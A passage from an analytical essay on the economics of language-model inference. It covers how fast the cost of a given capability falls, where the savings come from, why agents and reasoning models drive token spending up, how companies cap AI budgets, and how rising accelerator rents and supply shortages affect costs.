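| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a score, AIME practice papers | 2024–2025 | 91% | 11.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a score, GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A token of fixed quality, weighted by use | 2024–2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
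| Zhu | A token of fixed capability, unweighted | 2025–2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Du | An input token, cheapest tier | 2022–2026 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Du | An input token, middle tier | 2020–2025 | 36% | 1.6 |

People still quote an older, much wider range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, which Epoch AI published in 2025. Each figure in that range is for a different benchmark threshold. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower. The older work compared prices per token, which ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It also began a year earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and had about a tenth as many models for each benchmark.

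### Why the estimates differ

How fast the cost has fallen depends heavily on the subject of the test. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7-fold to 10-fold in games. Gundlach and colleagues also found the fastest fall in mathematics. Nobody has a good estimate for long programming jobs, which agents mostly do and which drive many customers' bills.

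The age of the performance level matters even more. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern across levels, with the price falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A writer can therefore get a dramatic number by picking a score that was new at the start of the period, as Epoch AI did with its 725-fold example.

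Short periods can also mislead, because the decline is uneven. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025: February, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September, when small versions of GPT-5 did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but GPT-5.6 Luna arrived near the end of that period, so the pause may be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Studies also differ in whether they follow the cheapest seller or all of them. With every model included, Gundlach and colleagues' rate for GPQA drops from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. This doesn't explain why Zhu's figure is so low, because even the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37 per cent a year in Zhu's data. Shorter answers may account for part of the gap, since Zhu's main index prices tokens and Epoch AI prices questions. Zhu also tried to measure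 the cost of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. That attempt used token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month and included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so it can't refute the 13-fold figure.

Differences in weighting probably explain much of the gap between Zhu's estimates and those of Zhang and colleagues. For 56 models with known usage in 2025, Zhu found that counting popular models more heavily raised the estimated annual decline from 86 to 95 per cent. The starting date is a less likely explanation, because Zhu's estimates from early 2024 onwards show an even slower decline.

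All of these methods except Du's rely on benchmark scores, which companies have an incentive to raise. If a small, cheap model has trained on the benchmark questions, or on very similar material, it can reach the threshold score without being as capable as the expensive model it appears to replace. The measured price then falls further than the price of useful work.

Zhu tested for this. Of nine benchmarks that link old models to new ones, six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if later models had seen the questions. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the annual fall dropped from 40 to 29 per cent in the main estimate, and from 59 to 32 per cent in a version that treats each model's estimated capability as accurate. The size of the decline therefore depends on a few old tests, though this doesn't prove contamination,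 because models from different years differ in other ways too.

If I relied on any one of these results, my reading would be too generous to the reply, but they all show costs falling. The rates that bear most directly on Altman's claim of a tenfold fall each year are those for the lowest cost of reaching a given score. Some are faster than his figure and others are slower.

### Where the savings came from

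Cheaper hardware, better serving software, better or smaller models, and thinner profit margins can each lower the price of a given capability. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each contributed, although they can't separate the effect of serving software from that of the models.

They start with open-weight models because any host can run these, so competition should hold the price close to the cost. Among the best of these models, the price of a given score on GPQA fell 4.6-fold a year. By their figures, hardware got 30 per cent cheaper a year for the same performance, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, meaning everything technical apart from the chips. They attribute the difference between open-weight models and the rest to falling margins.

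Their rates for all models and for open-weight models give the following division. The percentages are shares of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43-fold (21%) | 1.43-fold (15%) |
| Algorithms, including serving software | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
| Falling margins | 1.15-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
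| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The open-weight price for GPQA could have fallen anywhere from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year. That range includes the rate for all models, so the share of the decline attributed to profit margins could be zero. The result also depends on looking only at the best models for the money. Across all open-weight models, the GPQA price fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the makers of the other models were pursuing different goals, such as speed.

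Open-weight prices don't always follow costs either. Different hosts charged very different prices for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in June 2026, and Appenzeller thought that hosts' shrinking margins explained part of the earlier decline in prices. Any such change in margins is counted in the share of the decline attributed to algorithms.

The hardware figure is slightly too high in one respect and may be too low in another. Gundlach and colleagues take it from an Epoch AI article whose title gives a 30 per cent annual improvement in performance per dollar. That lowers the cost of a calculation by 23 per cent, not 30, so hardware's share should be slightly smaller. But performance here means arithmetic speed, and memory bandwidth often limits inference instead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic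 capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index of agent capacity also counts memory and the links between chips.

Together, those two numbers imply that a unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If chip buyers got that gain at no extra cost, hardware would have cut costs about 2.5-fold a year and algorithms only 1.8-fold. This calculation overstates hardware's contribution, since better memory and links cost money and the growth figures cover a later year. Still, it is a reason to treat the 70 per cent share for algorithms as a rough estimate.

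Du goes much further and says that hardware contributed −0.9 per cent of the fall in cost, which would mean it made inference very slightly more expensive. The paper attributes 103.7 per cent to a residual and doesn't show how either figure was calculated. The two figures don't add up to 100 per cent, and a residual would include changes in profit margins as well as better technology.

### Smaller models, better software and thinner margins

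Small models catch up with large ones, which is the clearest sign that models themselves have improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. No chip improves enough in a year to explain that. Developers can get more out of a small model by training it on better data or on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). They can also build a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

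Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best combinations of price and accuracy among higher-scoring open-weight models. Ordinary models were still better value at the lowest prices. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer on average, so their design may not account for all of their advantage.

None of the price studies measures the effect of serving software separately. The techniques described earlier can cut the cost of running a given model on given chips several-fold, but existing models' list prices have fallen by only 7 to 14 per cent a year on average. Companies must therefore either keep most of these savings or pass them on when they launch the next model. If they keep them, a model's gross margin rises for as long as it stays on sale, although most models soon lose their customers.

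Competition can bring a price down quickly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, and in early 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power rather than cost. Market power could explain some of the difference, but o1 may also have been a larger model, and DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin.

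Zitron correctly objects that companies can cut prices for reasons unrelated to cost, but such cuts can't keep compounding as technical savings can, so they explain only part of a rapid fall in prices. A company with a gross margin of 80 per cent charges five times its cost. If it ends up charging a quarter of its cost, its price falls 20-fold with no technical progress. At 13-fold a year, however, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Even this change in margin would leave a 110-fold fall in cost to explain, or 4.8-fold a year.

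### What this means for the hardware argument

Better chips and bigger data centres probably account for the smaller part of the fall in cost, though defenders of the industry often say they will bring it down. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, three years of cheaper hardware would reduce the cost of a given capability about threefold, while three years of algorithmic progress would reduce it about 34-fold.

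In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

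Kaplan was writing about training, but the costs of training and running a model are connected. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size, and with it the computation needed per token, grows with the square root of its training computation. If better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with a tenth of the training computation, the resulting model should be about a third of the size and cost about a third as much to run.

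Hardware still matters indirectly. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips. Cheaper chips therefore help a company find new ways to cut costs, as well as serve tokens.

The source of the savings affects who pays for them. The chip maker pays to design a better chip, and a company benefits by buying or renting it. The company pays for better models from its own research budget, which is part of F in the profit equation. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut research to show a profit, it would still gain from cheaper hardware and better serving software, but it would have to copy other companies' advances to keep up with the rest of the decline in cost.

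## Why spending rises while tokens get cheaper

The consulting firm Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450 per cent. Rogelberg (2026) cites these figures in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* to explain why cheaper tokens have not meant smaller bills. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price multiplies spending by 2.75.

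A provider's cost for a task is the number of tokens the task takes multiplied by the cost per token. The customer's bill works the same way:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

The price per token has fallen for a given model quality, but the number of tokens used per task has risen steeply since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Agents have increased it much further.

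### How one task came to use a million tokens

Providers normally bill a reasoning model's intermediate text as output. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives an example in which training a model to reason let it make good use of about 30 times as much of this text.

Agents raise spending by multiplying input tokens, because each call to the model resends the session's history, including the result of the latest search or software test. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Microsoft's office products in mid-2026. Each request to the deep research agent led to 9.4 model calls on average, compared with 2.5 in ordinary chat. The median history grew from about 10,000 tokens at the start of a research session to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

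If a history starts at s tokens and grows by a tokens per call, then over n calls the model reads:

total input = n × s + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose each call resends the whole history, which starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per call. By the 30th call the history holds 68,000 tokens, but the 30 calls together have processed 1.17 million. Doubling the number of calls to 60 raises the total to 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as many, so token use grows faster than the number of calls.

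Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared agents with chat. They ran eight models from 2025 on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code. Their sample conversations date from 2023, before reasoning models, so the ratio to a present-day chat is probably smaller. Token use also varied so much between models that the price per token is a poor guide to which model is cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same problems.

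Token counts overstate the rise in cost, however, because most of an agent's input is cached. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company whose requests to Claude Opus averaged 480,000 input tokens, 99.3 per cent of them cached. Caching cut the company's bill by 88.6 per cent compared with paying the full input price.

*TraceLab* (2026) reports average token counts for a single step of a coding agent running on Claude. The table uses these counts to break down the cost of a step at Claude Opus 4.7 rates, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price. It leaves out Anthropic's extra charge for writing to the cache. The chat reply in the table is the earlier example of a 3,000-word document and a 750-word answer.

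| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply: input | 4,000 | $5.00 | 2.0 cents |
| Chat reply: output | 1,000 | $25.00 | 2.5 cents |
| Agent step: history from the cache | 194,361 | $0.50 | 9.7 cents |
| Agent step: new input | 8,479 | $5.00 | 4.2 cents |
| Agent step: output | 690 | $25.00 | 1.7 cents |

The agent's step uses 41 times as many tokens as the chat reply but costs only 3.5 times as much, about 16 cents. A task of 30 such steps would cost about $4.70, roughly as much as a hundred chat replies.

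### Does the extra cost last?

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Ord argues that this training improves a model mainly by teaching it to use longer reasoning, so getting most of the gain requires paying for that longer reasoning every time. Unlike the cost of training, he writes, this cost "can't be made up in volume".

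Ord's evidence comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a company would need 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Early reinforcement learning was still good value because it added only about one per cent to the cost of training. Once it makes up half the cost, a further tenfold increase makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concludes that companies will have to rely on longer reasoning for further gains from computing power.

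In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that new abilities often depend on long outputs, which customers pay for on every use. But he estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

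The number of tokens needed for a fixed task can fall too, even as people give models larger tasks. Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points from charts whose scales OpenAI had removed. Better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more productive.

Denain cautions that very small models may never make good agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the outputs of large ones. His estimate has held up well so far. Epoch AI later measured more carefully and found an even faster fall, 13-fold a year across five benchmarks.

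Ord made a second argument about agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task an agent can complete half the time, where length is the time a human would need. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising with capability.

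Ord's evidence is weaker than this suggests. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, and Ord suspects these estimates are several times too high. He also counts the full budget allowed for each task as its cost, although an agent can finish many tasks for much less. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that longer tasks should cost more, as they do when people perform them, so an agent becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

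### Buyers follow the newest model

Customers get the saving Denain describes if they keep buying the same capability, but many don't. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed about 400 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks in summer 2026. A new frontier model appeared in the fourth week, and within two weeks it accounted for 45 per cent of the tokens the engineers used.

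Habit explains some of this. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that many users choose Claude Opus for everything, even emails (ABC News, *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, 2026). Users on the OpenRouter marketplace also moved to better models, so the average price they paid fell by only 17 per cent a year.

Denain is therefore right about any particular task, and Ord is right about a customer who always wants the best model. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI's article, a programming job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. A customer who needs that job done can wait two years and save 99 per cent, but one who moves on each year to the hardest job then possible may pay $50,000 every time.

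OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on the second kind of customer, so they can't count on their serving costs falling as fast as the price of old capabilities. That hurts them only if the customer doesn't pay for the extra tokens. Ord's remark about volume is true of free users and subscribers, but a company that sells each token at a profit earns more when a task uses more tokens.

### Cheaper tokens and total spending

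The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine burned coal more efficiently. An engine that needs half the coal makes each job cheaper, and if people then run more than twice as many jobs, they burn more coal in total. For language models, accelerator time corresponds to the coal, and the tokens it produces correspond to the jobs.

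Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. With an elasticity of e, a one per cent price cut raises sales by e per cent and changes revenue by roughly e − 1 per cent. Large price cuts need the full formula. If e is constant, then:

Q = k × p^(−e)

revenue = p × Q = k × p^(1 − e)

Here k is a constant for the size of the market. Dividing the price by f multiplies sales by f^e and revenue by f^(e − 1), so revenue rises only if e is greater than one. If e equals one, customers spend the same amount and get more tokens.

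The hypothetical company from earlier sold 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million. It paid $6 per million to serve them, spent $70 million on fixed costs, and lost $30 million. Suppose its price and its serving cost both fall tenfold.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 trillion | $32m | $13m | −$57m |
| 1 | 100 trillion | $100m | $40m | −$30m |
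| 1.24 | 175 trillion | $175m | $70m | $0 |
| 1.5 | 316 trillion | $316m | $126m | +$56m |

An elasticity just above one would raise revenue but leave the company with a loss. The company needs an elasticity of about 1.24 to break even, and a higher one if its fixed spending grows. The results in the table also depend on the serving cost falling as fast as the price. If the price fell to $1 but the serving cost fell only to $1.20, every extra token would add to the loss.

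Rising total spending doesn't show that cheaper tokens caused the rise. In Bain's figures, the price halved and use rose to 5.5 times its earlier level, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.5, but only if the lower price caused all of the growth. Models also improved during 2025 and agents became useful for more kinds of work, so companies would have bought more tokens even at the old price. If use would have tripled anyway, the price cut explains only a further 1.8-fold rise. The elasticity is then about 0.87, which means the cut reduced revenue below what it would otherwise have been.

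### Paid by the token or by the month

A company that charges by the token doubles its gross profit when use doubles. For a company that charges a flat fee:

profit on a subscriber = fee − tokens used × cost per token

If the cost per token falls tenfold but a subscriber starts using agents and consumes twenty times as many tokens, that subscriber costs twice as much to serve and pays the same fee.

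Subscribers use more tokens because the product changes, or because the company responds to lower costs by raising its limits. The company controls both, which makes the problem easier to manage than a price war. The Jevons paradox doesn't directly explain this increase. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another token, whatever the provider's costs are, so cheaper inference alone gives them no new reason to use more.

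Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suited chatbots because a typical person's use was predictable, and that with agents it no longer is. The same agent can use twice as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another. Token use varies far more between people. Over the five weeks at JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that a heavy user, at the 90th percentile, used 71 times as many tokens as a light one, at the 10th. A subscription fee that covers the heavy user's tokens would seem far too high to the light user.

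Anthropic has responded with limits on its subscriptions, and GitHub Copilot with metered billing. Customers may then cut their use, as the bank Citi did in June 2026 when it faced a change from flat fees to charges based on use. *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), which summarises internal documents obtained by the news site 404 Media, reports that Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its staff on 24 June. In an email, the bank attributed most of its high consumption to these models. Metering therefore protected the supplier from unpaid use but did not turn all of that use into revenue.

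Staff can also shift work to tools outside their AI budget. At a large Dutch health technology company, employees draft their ideas in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count towards that budget, and use Claude or OpenAI's Codex only for the final work. The example comes from SemiAnalysis's interviews with more than 50 companies, summarised in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, 龙's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. When one supplier charges by the token, a competitor with a flat fee may end up doing more work for no extra revenue.

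### Customers set limits

Early in 2026, some large companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber ranked its teams by their use of AI tools and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) describes how, by June, AT&T was restricting access to GitHub Copilot and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard.

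Companies continued to limit AI spending in the autumn. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance to $200 and was planning limits as low as $25 for some teams. Even a $25 daily limit allows more than $500 of spending in a working month. Tilo also reports that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected $1 billion or more a year.

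Another of Tilo's examples, a $29 monthly cap at Accenture, is less clear because the company denies having set a firm limit. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) explains that Accenture pays the $29 centrally and charges anything above it to project budgets.

Surveys suggest that concern about costs is widespread, but they give little evidence of how much spending has changed. *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) reports a finding by Cloudera, a software company, that 89 per cent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. A company that only switched to a cheaper model could count as having redesigned its plans. A July survey by the consulting firm EY (2026) found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach, which is even vaguer.

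Managers have some reason for doubt. Agarwal and colleagues found that JetBrains engineers made only about 10 per cent more commits (saved changes to code) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. This is a correlation, and commits leave out much of what agents do. In nearly nine out of ten evaluations of a coding agent, technical staff said they had also used it for work such as research or planning. Still, a finance department that sees only the bill and the commits will probably want to limit spending.

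SemiAnalysis concluded from its interviews that the press had exaggerated the problem. It blamed the extreme cases on bad incentives and found that companies were still spending. Most of the companies had hard limits, but these varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per person a month and Workday and Stripe about $2,000, while the limit at a large travel technology company started at $200 and rose to tens of thousands of dollars for some jobs. SemiAnalysis met some of these customers at an AI industry conference, so they may be keener on AI than most. In data from the payments company Ramp, the median customer spent only $136 per employee a year on AI, while the top one per cent spent about $90,000.

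Limits can also push companies to use tokens better. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in August that costs had fallen while the number of employees using the most advanced tools quadrupled. Rogelberg attributes the lower cost per token to better caching, a different default model and showing engineers what they spend. Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more computing in total.

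A spending limit can keep a price cut from raising the seller's revenue. If a customer always spends a fixed budget in full, halving the price doubles the tokens bought and leaves revenue unchanged, so the elasticity is exactly one. In the table above, the company with that elasticity still loses $30 million after costs fall tenfold. Most developers are probably well below their limits, since Anthropic puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 a month. The limits mainly affect the heaviest users, whose growing use had been adding most to the bills.

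## Scarce hardware and the price of an accelerator-hour

Cost per token is the hourly price of an accelerator divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour, so higher hardware prices can cancel out efficiency gains. The hourly price rose in 2026, and for companies that rented at short notice, it probably rose faster than the software improved.

Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, publishes hourly rents for the main accelerators. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that its figure for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. By early December it was $8.92, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The table applies these rents to a hypothetical company that initially produces two million output tokens per chip-hour and keeps its chips fully busy.

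| Date and output | Rent per hour | Output tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | 2 million | $1.16 |
| Late April, same output | $4.95 | 2 million | $2.48 |
| Late April, output doubled | $4.95 | 4 million | $1.24 |
| Early December, output doubled | $8.92 | 4 million | $2.23 |
| Early December, output up 3.9-fold | $8.92 | 7.7 million | $1.16 |

If the company had doubled its output by late April, the gain would not quite have offset the rise in rent. By December it would have needed nearly four times its original output to return to the March cost. If output had grown at the 3.2-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, it would have risen 2.4-fold over the nine months, and the company would have paid about 60 per cent more in December than in March for the same capability.

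Few companies rent all their chips this way. A company that owns its chips pays nothing extra when rents rise, though it gives up the chance to rent them out at the higher price. A company with a five-year contract pays the agreed rate until the contract ends. Higher rents mainly affect new capacity, so they hurt fast-growing companies most.

Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rising accelerator rents and falling token prices have left the industry's cost structure "underwater". The two price trends alone don't prove this, because costs per token also depend on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. But they show that a company renting at market rates has less and less room for error.

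### Rents since 2023

An earlier shortage ended quickly. In 2023 Nvidia's H100 rented for $8 an hour, if a customer could find one. By October 2024 seven resale markets were offering it for less than $2, according to *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024). Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported in October 2025 that the price of an H100 server at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had fallen 88 per cent since January 2024. The newer B200 fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later, according to Financial Times figures in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*.

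The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to an index introduced in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). October was the index's low point. Techzine's headline had predicted a collapse, and most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as newer chips arrived.

SemiAnalysis attributes the turn to growing use of open-weight models and agents, followed by a jump in memory prices in January. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators delayed or abandoned new installations as a result, which reduced the supply of computing just as demand was growing. By March, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s at AWS, and others had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

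Rents kept rising through the summer. On 7 September Ornn's figures were $3.28 for the H100, up 22 per cent in a month, $4.56 for the newer H200 and $6.75 for the B200, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get the latest chips were apparently turning to older ones. The H100's rent was still rising four years after the chip went on sale, which bears on how long accelerators stay useful.

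These figures are imprecise because they depend on how rental prices are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions gave $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. SemiAnalysis explains that sellers negotiate most rentals privately, for six months or longer, and that posted prices often stay the same for months and then jump. For the B200, Ornn's figure rose 40 per cent over the three months to early December, but 中财网 describes the rise in SemiAnalysis's figure as mild. The December rent in the worked example is therefore probably near the top of what companies paid.

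### Why supply responds slowly

Making an accelerator requires an advanced processor, packaging and fast memory, and running it requires a building with enough electricity. A shortage of any of these can delay the rest.

Advanced chip manufacturing depends heavily on one company, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the processors for most leading accelerators. A new factory takes years to build and equip, and each batch of chips then spends months in production. TSMC therefore can't add factories in time to meet a sudden surge in orders, though it can shift some capacity from other products, such as phone chips. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis listed N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, among the industry's main shortages.

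Packaging joins the processor to its memory with wiring much denser than an ordinary circuit board can carry. It requires specialised machines and careful testing, because a fault here can ruin both an expensive processor and its memory. A packaging line takes less time to build than a chip factory, but its owner still has to order the equipment well before customers need the capacity.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips. The three companies that make nearly all of it also make ordinary memory, so switching production to one reduces the supply of the other. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices in early 2026 to be about four times as high as a year before for one common kind of ordinary memory, and about five times as high for another. Servers use both kinds, so even an operator that had secured its accelerators faced higher server costs.

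No accelerator can ship without all three, so chip shipments are an indirect measure of these bottlenecks in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in its third fiscal quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second, and the total computing power of its quarterly TPU shipments doubled. Industry-wide growth was slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Chip supply was still growing fast, but Epoch AI said in November that demand continued to exceed it.

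Data centres are slow to build because developers need land, permits, cooling equipment and a lot of money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Phillips expects costs to rise further because of higher borrowing costs and growing political resistance to construction, an issue in the November US elections. 中财网 warns that chip makers may soon produce more chips than data centres can install. A shortage of data centres, rather than chips, would then limit how much computing customers could rent.

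A finished data center can sit idle for lack of electricity. A utility may need years to add power stations and transmission lines for a customer that uses a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some developers install their own gas turbines, but turbine makers also have long backlogs, and SemiAnalysis reported in spring that demand for AI had pushed up turbine prices. The political resistance that Phillips describes could also slow new power projects. Nobody has shown, however, how much computing capacity was waiting for electricity in late 2026.

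### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, for a model of fixed size and prompts of fixed length. This was the growth rate of arithmetic capacity, which eventually sets the limit because memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. The available measures of demand were growing about tenfold a year, so Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near or had already begun.

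It used two kinds of evidence for demand. Google's products were processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both numbers had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated what would happen if every software engineer who used AI daily did so as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple:

30 million engineers × 47% who use AI daily × 1 to 25 million output tokens each = 14 to 350 trillion output tokens a day

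That is between 200 million and 4 billion a second. The lower end comes from average use at Meta, and the upper end from a report that Apple allowed some engineers to spend $300 a day. But the $300 allowance is a maximum, so treating it as normal use exaggerates demand.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the token totals have a more basic weakness because nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens. A token in a search summary from a small model counts the same as a token from a frontier model that costs many times more to run. Providers also changed their prices during the year, so some of the growth may reflect cheaper tokens.

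The token totals also don't show that the world was short of chips in May, and rising rents are better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which provided about 40 per cent of the world's computing power, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with fairly short prompts. If eight-ninths of the world's 5 billion tokens a second were input, only about 560 million were output, less than 3 per cent of that capacity. Real racks may achieve only a fifth of the assumed speed, but these chips would still have had plenty of spare capacity. Longer prompts, larger models, training and research must have taken up much of it. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second.

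Comparing the two growth rates is also misleading, because the supply figure leaves out progress in algorithms. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, capacity measured in tokens of constant quality grows 3.4 × 3.2, or about 11-fold, which would keep up with tenfold growth in demand. But many customers move to the newest model and use up the computing power saved. Epoch AI expected a shortage to divide the market, with higher prices for the largest models and everyday users switching to smaller, cheaper ones.

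Estimates of the world's computing power usually count how many operations its chips can perform each second. In November Epoch AI published a better measure of supply, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). These matter especially for agents, because chips must read a lot from memory to process their long histories.

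Nvidia's GB300 rack can do 50 per cent more four-bit arithmetic than its GB200 rack and has 54 per cent more memory, but it reads that memory no faster. It might therefore be barely faster for an agent with a long history, although it could hold more such agents at once. Counting only arithmetic would make it look 50 per cent better at every job.

Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to get the growth rates mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold for agent work and 2.6-fold for arithmetic. In May, Epoch AI had expected capacity for short and long prompts to grow at nearly the same rate. The newer result suggests hardware was improving fastest for the work where a shortage seemed most likely.

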